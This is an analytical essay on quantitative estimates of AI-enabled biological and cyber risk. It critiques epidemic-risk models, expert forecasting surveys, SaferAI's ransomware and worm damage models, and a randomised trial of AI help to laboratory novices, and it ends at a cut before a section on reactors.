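Righetti reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but both figures are medians of the simulation, not means. One sign of this is that the published inputs give 3,750 deaths (0.15% of 2.5 million), not 2,000. The 2.5 million is itself close to a mean, since a lognormal curve with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million.

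Righetti does not publish the mean number of deaths, but a lognormal curve fitted to the published 90% ranges gives an approximate value. For the baseline range of 146 to 35,000 deaths a year:

σ = ln(35,000 / 146) / 3.29 = 1.67

median = √(146 × 35,000) ≈ 2,260

mean = 2,260 × exp(1.67²/2) ≈ 9,000

The same calculation for the AI scenario gives a much larger gap in absolute terms:

| Scenario | Published median | Published 90% range | Mean of the fitted curve |
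|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,000 | 146 to 35,000 | About 9,000 |
| AI scenario | 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 | About 79,000 |

If the fitted curve is roughly right, 14,000 understates expected deaths by a factor of five or six. The yearly probabilities are also medians. Fitting curves to their ranges gives expected frequencies of about 0.4% and 3.5%. Multiplying these by 2.5 million deaths gives 10,000 and 87,000 expected deaths a year, close to the figures in the table.

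The fitted means are rough. About half of the 79,000 comes from possibilities above the upper limit of 305,000, and the published range doesn't show how far above that limit the true value might be. If the real distribution ends soon after 305,000, the mean is much lower. An analyst with access to the simulation could find the actual mean by averaging the draws.

The difference also affects the estimated harm in dollars. Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, following US government practice, so the median estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year comes to about $100 billion, which Righetti compares with the level of harm that OpenAI's safety framework defines as severe. With the fitted means, the increase is about 70,000 deaths, or $610 billion. Righetti's appendix also discusses a value of $3 million per death, which may suit a worldwide estimate better. At that value, the increase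 is $36 billion using the medians and $210 billion using the means. The apparent match with $100 billion therefore depends on using medians and on the value assigned to each death, neither of which has anything to do with biology. Averaging properly, with the means, strengthens the case for treating the harm as severe, since the increase then exceeds $100 billion at either value.

### Eleven reviewers

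Righetti paid six subject experts and five superforecasters to review the model in March and April 2025. He asked each to spend about five hours reading a draft, entering their own values and then giving an overall judgement, which could differ from the product of those values. They saw one another's answers and could revise their own.

Their median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% a year (90% range 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) in the AI scenario. Median deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. These results are close to Righetti's for a subject this uncertain.

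However, the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and values before giving their own, and may have stayed too close to them. Righetti acknowledged this but accepted it so that the reviewers could have detailed evidence. The reviewers also disagreed strongly, which the group medians do not show. Some gave 90% ranges that did not overlap. One decided against raising the value for intent in the AI scenario because it seemed too speculative, and two others made similar points. Another did not know how to judge operational success given laboratory success, because the two were too intertwined.

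The medians aren't always consistent with each other either. Among the six experts, the median chance of an epidemic tripled from 0.2% to 0.6% in the AI scenario, but median deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Righetti took the median separately for each question, so the figures don't describe any one reviewer's beliefs.

### Asking about the epidemic directly

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked for the probability of the outcome directly instead of multiplying step probabilities. They surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters on the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

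The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, this fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. These estimates imply that the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. The 0.4% estimate assumes that the safeguards work as described, but a determined attacker might find a company or a model without them.

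*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 forecasters about a similar event, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the forecasters disagreed widely. A quarter said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The median fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned that AI had not significantly helped novices in a laboratory trial.

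Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if a future trial found more success. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the novices using AI succeeded at the core tasks and 1.3% if 50% did, so a tenfold rise in laboratory success raised the estimated risk about fourfold. This is fairly close to the result in Righetti's model, where an elevenfold rise in success among graduates triples the risk by itself. Righetti's headline figure, a sevenfold rise in risk, also depends on assumptions about intent and about who else benefits.

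The 1.5% forecast has been partly tested. Most participants in the 2025 survey expected AI to match the best virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecasts predicted their later beliefs well, estimates should have risen towards 1.5%, but the later panel's median was still 0.3%. Its members may have been more sceptical than the first group, or they may have expected safeguards to work. People may also overestimate how much a test result will change their minds when the result is still hypothetical.

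### Why similar medians prove little

Righetti considers the model's 0.15% close to the survey's 0.3%, but the two figures measure different things. The model counts deliberate attacks by tiny groups that kill at least 10,000 people. The survey counts epidemics that kill more than 100,000 and have any human cause, including laboratory accidents and attacks by states. The higher threshold makes little difference, because about 95% of the epidemics in Righetti's model would pass it. If both numbers were right, all accidents, states and larger groups together would contribute only about 0.15% a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for experiments with dangerous flu strains was 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, so ten such laboratories alone could account for that much or far more.

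The two estimates are not independent either. Righetti, one of the survey's authors, used its answers on how long attackers would persist and how likely they were to succeed in the laboratory. The institute recommended the five superforecasters who reviewed the model because they had given high-quality answers in the survey. Righetti did not know the survey's 0.3% when making the 0.15% estimate, but a mistake that many specialists share would affect both.

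The survey's answers are inconsistent with one another. Putting its central answers on intent into Righetti's model gives an epidemic risk of about 4% a year from lone attackers alone, 13 times the 0.3% that the median expert gave for all human causes combined. Either the respondents greatly overestimated how many people would try, or the model's probabilities for the later steps are much too high. The first explanation seems more likely, since some respondents implied that one PhD in a thousand would attempt such an attack each year.

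Older forecasts differ much more from Righetti's baseline on the worst cases. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts forecasts of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, into yearly rates. For the years to 2030, superforecasters' answers implied 0.04% a year and experts' 0.18%. In Righetti's baseline, only about one epidemic in a thousand would kill that many people, so the yearly chance is over a hundred times lower than even the superforecasters' figure. The older question also covered states and well-funded groups, which may explain part of the gap. Still, anyone who believes those forecasts should expect far more deaths than Righetti's model implies, even if they accept its estimate of how often epidemics begin.

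### What the critics dispute

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks and found it speculative and thin. The research organisation RAND gave some of its 45 study participants a language model as well as the internet, and their attack plans did not score significantly higher than those of participants with only the internet. OpenAI found no significant benefit among 100 participants. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from one of its models but did not publish enough detail for others to judge the result.

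Small studies can easily miss a real effect, and the models these studies tested are now far out of date. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts RAND's earlier result with a December 2025 warning from RAND researchers that current AI models do increase the risk of biological weapons. The two works used different methods and measured different outcomes, so the later one does not refute the earlier. But the conclusion that language models offer little beyond what the internet provides is outdated as a general statement about AI.

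Peppin and colleagues' objection about the rest of the chain has held up better. They argued that access to information is only an early step, and that no study had measured how it affects the later ones. They also called for analysts to consider the whole chain, including materials, skills and facilities. Righetti did this, but had to fill the gaps between the steps with judgement. For instance, nearly half of the estimated increase comes from the assumption that more people would attempt an attack if they knew AI could help them, but no experiment in the model shows how many more would.

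The evidence also comes from a small group of people. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in every study that Peppin and colleagues list as comparing a language model with the internet alone. Righetti used an earlier report by the same firm to help estimate the chance of escalation, and the firm's owner was one of the six expert reviewers. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a specialised field and doesn't make the judgements wrong, but it makes agreement between the sources weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

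Other critics think the field is studying the wrong attackers. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, the blogger almauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist, who argue that AI companies focus too much on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" model. Righetti chose lone attackers because they are the least able to succeed today and so have the most to gain from AI, and describes the result as closer to a lower limit for biological risk as a whole. This answers the objection to the estimate, but it doesn't help a company decide which dangers to test for, because an estimate for one route doesn't show how large the risk from the others is.

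Later work has kept the same basic structure. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* proposes an automated way to turn tests of AI systems into a measure of real-world biological risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which draws on Righetti's account of the barriers attackers face, multiplies attack frequency, conditional step probabilities and casualties, and lets a step succeed by any of several routes. In this framework, if an AI system makes the first step easier, the whole product rises in proportion. That is correct only if the later step probabilities stay the same. Righetti's reasoning about operational success suggests they would fall, because AI would let less capable people through the first step.

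## AI-enabled cyberattacks: linking test scores to damage

Righetti estimated the risk of an epidemic for a few hypothetical test results. In December 2025, SaferAI published a method that estimates yearly damage for any score an AI system gets on a test. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, it estimates the four terms of SaferAI's formula (number of attacker groups, attempts per group per year, chance of success and damage per success), first for attackers with no useful help from AI, then for attackers whose AI systems can solve harder and harder test tasks.

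### Nine kinds of attack

Murray and colleagues combined standard lists of attackers, targets and methods, which gave 560 possible scenarios. They dropped unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence networks, and preferred attacks with a long record. The last column of the table shows how the estimated damage changed when attackers had the best AI systems of late 2025:

| Attacker | Attack | Damage with AI |
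|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Phishing for passwords to sell | Higher |
| Ten-person criminal group | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Higher |
| Ten-person criminal group | Ransomware against a small firm | Higher |
| Ten-person criminal group | Ransomware against a large firm | Lower |
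| Leading state-level hackers | Sabotage of a small power company | Higher |
| Leading state-level hackers | Sabotage of a large power company | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker | Lower |

The selection favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars. Murray and colleagues accept this because they expect new kinds of attack to make up little of the risk over the next twelve months.

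### Ransomware without AI

In the small-firm ransomware scenario, a group breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the firm's files, encrypts the originals and demands payment. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of such groups with a separate chain of estimates. They start from about 700 criminals or groups that rent ransomware from its developers. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person groups, that 80 of those attack firms of the right size, that 32 of those both steal and encrypt data, and that about 10 of those break in through software flaws.

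This chain draws on industry statistics but depends heavily on judgement. The sources' figures for the share of ransomware cases that involve data theft ranged from about 30% to 96%, and Murray and colleagues used 40%. Using 90% would have more than doubled both the number of groups and the estimated damage.

They assume about 200 attempts per group per year, or 2,000 in total. Multiplying their most likely values by hand shows where the attacks fail:

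| Step | Chance of success | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | 1,200 |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 600 |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 420 |
| Spread through the network | 65% | 273 |
| Encrypt the firm's systems | 80% | 218 |
| Get paid | 30% | 66 |

These groups aim for about $100,000 per payment, so 66 payments come to about $6.6 million a year. This excludes recovery costs, which firms bear whether or not they pay. The table omits nearly certain steps, such as collecting the files (90%). Including them would lower the result slightly.

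If AI made every step in the table certain, the number of payments would rise 30-fold. The number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage per attack have no such limit, and the experts disagreed about them far more than about the probabilities.

### From a test score to a step probability

There are no data on how much an AI system with a given test score helps a criminal, so Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol to collect experts' estimates. In a typical question, the expert supposes that an AI system succeeds at a particular test task more than nine times out of ten but usually fails at anything harder. The expert then estimates how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to develop the malware the group needs.

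The tasks come from two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Cybench has about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has about 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to report. Each term in the model is tied to one benchmark. Experts estimate the step probability for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and interpolating between their estimates gives a curve that converts a benchmark score into a step probability.

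In an invented example, an expert puts the chance of breaking in at 62% for the two easiest tasks, 80% for the third and about 90% for the last two. A system that scores halfway between the second and third tasks would get 71%. The chance without AI is 60%, so this system would raise the number of successful attacks by about 18% if nothing else changed. The experts' real estimates for this step also stayed flat at first, then jumped and flattened again. The experts thought an AI's ability to do the easy tasks would hardly help an attacker, while the harder tasks involve the kind of flaw that lets an attacker in.

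A real AI system rarely fits such a curve neatly, because it may fail an easy task and solve a hard one. The best system Murray and colleagues found for BountyBench had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113, so they looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14 and three harder ones.

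### Combining the answers

Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of groups, they use a PERT distribution, which has a lower limit a, a most likely value m and an upper limit b. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

With a most likely value of 10 and limits of 0 and 100, the mean is about 23.

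Each round of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random and draws every term from that expert's curves. This matters because an expert who expects AI to raise one term a lot often expects the same for the others. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four terms and another thinks it changes none. Drawing from one expert at a time multiplies their product by either 16 or 1, which averages 8.5. Picking an expert separately for each term would give an average of 1.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 5. The method still treats the errors within one expert's answers as independent.

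When an attacker needs several things to work, the model multiplies their probabilities (an AND gate). When any one of several methods is enough and the attacker can try them all, it uses an OR gate:

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) …

If two methods have success chances of 40% and 30%, AND gives a combined chance of 12% and OR gives 58%. If each attacker can try only one method, the chance is between 30% and 40%, depending on which method attackers choose.

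### What the nine models found

With the AI systems of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for amateur phishing. The estimates were significantly higher still for AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and present them mainly as a starting point for criticism.

The falls for espionage and for ransomware against large firms are probably partly an artefact. Language models simulating experts generated these estimates, often with the rationale that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI. In the PERT example, narrowing the range from 0–100 to 5–15 lowers the mean from 23 to 10, although the most likely value stays at 10. Expected damage can therefore fall even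 when the estimate of the most likely outcome is the same with AI as without it.

Murray and colleagues work out how much each term contributes to an increase in damage by comparing the logarithms of the changes. If AI doubles the number of groups and multiplies the chance of success by 1.5, damage triples, and the number of groups accounts for 63% of the increase (ln 2 / ln 3). No single term contributed the most in every scenario, and the number of attempts per group never did. Among the steps of an attack, AI helped most with breaking in, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

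### Language models as experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. With ten terms and five tasks per benchmark, each specialist had to make 50 estimates twice. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

For the other eight scenarios, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer in five different roles, such as malware analyst and network defender. They compared its answers with those of the human experts on the scenario that both had judged. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about 37 times smaller. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were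 more than ten times as large as Claude's.

Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. The human average depended on a few very high possibilities, and one expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently without noticing. But the simulated experts sometimes predicted less damage from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense if it can also solve all the easier ones. They also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right because all five were the same language model.

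### Three falsified estimates

The check in which a specialist objected to three falsified probabilities is less impressive in detail. Murray and colleagues had warned him that some values might be false. These were the three steps, all from a ransomware attack:

| Step | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
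| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collect files | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle |

He noticed the direction of each error, and his comments were closer to the original values than to the false ones. This suggests that a warned reviewer can catch large mistakes in a familiar kind of attack. It does not show that the original values were right, or that he would have objected without the warning. The steps he judged did not involve AI, so the test did not measure whether anyone can spot a wrong estimate of how much AI helps.

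### What the models leave out

The OR gates contain only the methods that the analysts listed. A common remedy is to add a "leak" term, a small chance that an unlisted method works, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Omitting the leak makes the most difference for well-defended targets. If two listed methods have chances of 1% and 2%, the OR gate gives 3%, and adding a 10% chance that an unlisted method works raises this to 13%. If the listed methods have chances of 40% and 30%, the same leak raises the result only from 58% to 62%.

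The models also treat the chance of success and the number of attackers as independent, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak, with 10 groups and a 5% success rate, or strong, with 30 groups and a 15% success rate. If each group makes one attempt, the expected number of successes is 2.5, but drawing the number of groups and the success rate separately gives 2. The error could also go the other way, because newcomers who rely on AI may be less skilled than established criminals and lower the average success rate.

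More seriously, the method probably understates the worst losses. Experts estimate the average damage per attack and their uncertainty about it, and they can easily overlook rare disasters when thinking about an average. If 999 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion, the average is $1.1 million, 11 times the typical loss. The PERT curve adds to the problem because it stops at a fixed upper limit. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

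Other simplifications push the estimates up. The models assume that defenders do not improve as AI does, and that attackers can use an AI system's full abilities despite any safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest that once safeguards become harder to defeat, modellers should multiply by the chance that attackers get full access.

### Benchmarks that age

Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks that the AI systems of 2025 were far from solving completely. The best scores they used were 55% on most of Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) report that AI systems were still weak at turning software flaws into working attacks in 2025 but improved dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

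The results for late-2025 AI are therefore out of date, and the results for AI that solves both benchmarks are probably a better guide to current systems. Those damage estimates may still be too low, because the curve ends at the hardest task. Two systems that solve every task get the same estimate even if one is far more capable. Extending the curve requires harder tasks and a new round of expert judgements, which may be out of date soon after the experts finish.

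Neither benchmark measures skills such as negotiating a ransom. Some of the human experts pointed out that good programming used to be a sign that a language model was good at most things, but that newer training methods can produce models that excel at technical work without being much better at writing.

### Asking about the damage directly

A critic of SaferAI's method argued that experts would do better if they saw a full description of a new AI system and estimated the yearly damage directly. They could then allow for effects that the chain of steps omits: profitable attacks attract more attackers, defenders spend more when losses rise, and companies can use the same AI to find and fix their own flaws. The critic also thought that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading, because experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree about the structure of the model,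 which the analysts chose for them.

SaferAI's researchers replied that experts found narrow questions easier, and that some older studies had found that breaking a problem down produced more accurate estimates. Experts who judge the total directly may each imagine a different attack. The chain also shows which steps contribute most to the damage, which helps defenders decide what to protect. But the researchers conceded that recombining the answers could lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain, and said they would like to use direct estimates to correct the chain.

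The critic's point about structure is strong, because attackers and defenders respond to each other and the models hold both fixed. But neither side had tested whether experts allow for this correctly when they judge the total.

### Computer worms

Halstead and Righetti, both at GovAI, used both approaches. They studied worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) that encrypt, erase or corrupt data. They estimate that the two best-known cases, both in 2017, caused about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya) of damage. An accidental off switch stopped WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Without these limits, either might have cost around $100 billion.

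Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle is obtaining what they call an elite exploit, a way to take control of widely used software remotely, without the user doing anything. Hackers leaked several of these from the US National Security Agency in April 2017, and both worms used them within two months. Individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, before security improved, which suggests that many people would try if they could.

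The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, with 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters in each round. They compared a world without further AI progress with one in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months. In the second case, they assumed that anyone could download the AI system and that it had no safeguards.

Multiplying a chain of estimates for capability, willingness and damage gave an extra cost of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, counting only the first major worm. When respondents judged the outcome directly, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. If the new total is $20 billion, the increase is $10 billion to $16 billion,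 at or above the top of the chain's range. Part of the gap arises because the chain leaves out damage from later worms.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the respondents had read an earlier version of the report before answering. They also disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level hackers are. The need for an elite exploit may also be less of an obstacle than it is in the model. Scientific American describes an AI-driven worm, built in an isolated virtual environment, that does not depend on a single weakness. If such worms became practical, attackers could do without an elite exploit, and the chain would omit that route.

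The respondents also judged how two policies would change the risk compared with unrestricted release. A company could keep the AI system on its own servers with safeguards, or it could give trusted defenders a four-month head start before letting anyone download it. The median respondent thought each policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed strongly about how much. Several expected safeguards to stop mainly unskilled attackers, and some doubted that four months would be long enough to fix the flaws defenders found.

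The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti consider both dates too late in light of Claude Mythos. They do not think AI has met their condition, because nobody has publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they cannot rule out that such a version would meet it.

### Feedback from real attacks

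Ransomware attacks are frequent enough that records can show whether an estimate is wrong. The calculation for small firms gave 66 payments a year. If that is right, random variation would put the yearly number between about 50 and 82 in most years. If AI doubled the average to 132, one year of complete records would be enough to show it. Righetti's estimates for an epidemic are much harder to check. The chance of a decade without one is 98.5% if the risk is 0.15% a year and 90% if it is 1%, so a decade without an epidemic would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

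Murray and colleagues accept this kind of test. They write that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and actual damage did not change, that would be strong evidence against the model. They also hope to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps attackers.

Real records are far from complete, though, because many victims keep attacks secret and few sources count failed attempts. Other changes can also hide the effect of AI. For example, the figures Murray and colleagues collected for the ransomware service LockBit fell from about $53,000 per attack in 2020–2023 to about $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted it. Murray and colleagues also used counts of past successful attacks to help estimate the number of attempts, so agreement with those counts would not be an independent check.

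We would learn little about the largest attacks even from complete records of ordinary ones. Suppose the chance of a $10 billion worm is 3% a year without AI and 9% with it. The chance of going five years without such a worm would be 86% without AI and 62% with it, so five years without one would not be enough to tell which rate was right. The two worms of 2017 cost about $11 billion together, which averages $0.4 billion a year over 1998 to 2025. The survey respondents expected several times that yearly cost even without further AI progress, so they must have thought that such worms would become more frequent or far more destructive than any so far.

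## Checking an estimate of something that has not happened

There are no recorded epidemics started by lone attackers, so an estimate of their frequency can't be checked against a count, as an estimate of ransomware payments can. The lack of cases can rule out very high rates, but for a stricter check, analysts have to test individual steps in the chain or look at how accurate earlier estimates of the same kind were.

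### What quiet years rule out

If events happen at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in T years is exp(−rate × T). This drops to 5% when rate × T is about 3. After T years without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

3 / T

Fifty years without the event exclude only rates above 6% a year. Lowering that bound to 0.15%, Righetti's median for an epidemic without advanced AI, would take 2,000 years without the event.

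Choosing between two specific rates is also slow. Suppose one analyst believes in a rate of 0.15% a year and another in 1.05%, which is seven times as high. Over t quiet years, the odds in favour of the lower rate grow by a factor of

exp((0.0105 − 0.0015) × t)

This factor takes about 330 years without an epidemic to reach 20. A single epidemic would multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by seven, cancelling the evidence from about 216 years without one.

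The 3/T bound ignores whatever the analyst believed beforehand. An analyst who starts with a prior can use a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for quantities that cannot be negative. Its density at a rate λ is proportional to λ<sup>a−1</sup> × exp(−bλ), and its mean is a/b. The chance of T quiet years is exp(−λT), so multiplying the two only changes b to b + T, and the mean falls to

a / (b + T)

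Take a wide prior with a = 0.5 and b = 50 years:

| Quiet years | Mean rate per year | 95th percentile | 3/T bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3.8% | None |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 6% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

Fifty quiet years halve the expected frequency, mainly by making high rates less likely. The probability that the rate is above 3.8% falls from 5% to about 0.6%, while the probability that it is below 0.1% rises only from 25% to 35%. For a more confident analyst with a = 4 and b = 400, the prior mean is again 1%, but 50 quiet years lower it only to 0.89%. In effect, the analyst's prior opinion carries as much weight as b years of records.

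These calculations assume a constant rate. If the rate has doubled every five years, it was far lower during most of the quiet period. Fifty quiet years then count as only about seven at today's rate, so the upper bound on today's rate is 42% a year instead of 6%. If the wide prior describes today's rate, its mean falls only to 0.87%. The long quiet period before capable AI models existed therefore provides almost no evidence about how much risk they have added.

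### A trial of one step

Researchers can test some steps even when they cannot test the whole chain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit research group, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It gave 76 of them internet access alone, and gave the other 77 internet access plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

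The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

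The table compares the results with the values that Hong and colleagues had used to decide how many people to recruit:

| Task | Internet only, planned | Internet only, actual | With AI, planned | With AI, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

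Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three tasks, so the trial found no significant benefit on its main measure. With so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. An unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

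The trial closely resembles the test in Righetti's main scenario, in which AI raises the share of graduates who can make a virus by ten percentage points. In the trial, the difference was −1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9. Mid-2025 AI models therefore probably did not meet that condition, even though the virus in the trial is easier to make than influenza.

The planned values were also a chained estimate, based on expert advice and pilot tests. The values for cloning and virus production were both more than three times too high for the internet group, and 5.5 and 3.5 times too high for the AI group. All four errors were in the same direction, and they were large for steps that specialists had been able to try out first.

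The results also show how much steps can depend on one another. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* states that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. That is true only if each chance is conditional on success at the earlier tasks. Multiplying the success rates in the table gives 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the AI group, well below the 6.6% and 5.2% who completed all three. Five of the nine internet users who produced the virus (56%) had also succeeded at cloning, compared with 18% of the whole internet group. Skill probably explains part of this, and so does persistence, because people who dropped out early were counted as failing every task they had not completed.

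### How well forecasters predicted the trial

Parry and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. These were their median forecasts for the share of people who would complete all three tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
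| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, the biosecurity experts were in between, and the virologists did worst despite knowing the most about the work. The groups were small, but this order held in more than three-quarters of the samples that Parry and colleagues redrew from the data. The virologists may have forgotten how hard these tasks are for beginners. But the virologists' medians implied a smaller proportional benefit from AI, a rise of one third instead of a doubling, which is closer to the pooled estimate of 1.42.

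Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and reconsidered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial had been most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The estimates also moved closer together, partly because the forecasters had seen one another's answers.

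The forecasters who predicted the laboratory step accurately had initially given outbreak estimates only slightly lower than everyone else's. A small change in the outbreak estimates was reasonable, since laboratory skill is only one factor in the chain.

### What the trial leaves untested

The trial tested whether beginners could succeed in the laboratory. It did not include trained biologists, and it did not test how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could obtain materials and avoid the police, or whether an outbreak would spread. Much of the risk in Righetti's model depends on these untested parts.

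Righetti, who helped run the trial, wrote about it for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and warned that the trial may underestimate what AI can do in practice. For instance, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four leading AI models while it was running.

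In the computer-based tests reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to more than 17%. A later analysis of the laboratory trial's chat records and notebooks suggests that the need for hands-on skill that text cannot teach explains only part of the gap.

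In the AI group, 60 people ordered materials for the cloning task and 12 completed it. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that only 29 had used a plan that could work, often because the AI had given the others bad advice. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

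This matters for forecasting because better models can correct bad advice much more easily than poor laboratory technique. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people had received a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, the AI group's overall success rate would have been 32% instead of 16%. That is probably too optimistic, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, the forecasters' median prediction of a 7% success rate on all three tasks with AI, if the trial were repeated in 2026, may be too low.

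### Reactors: prediction and experience

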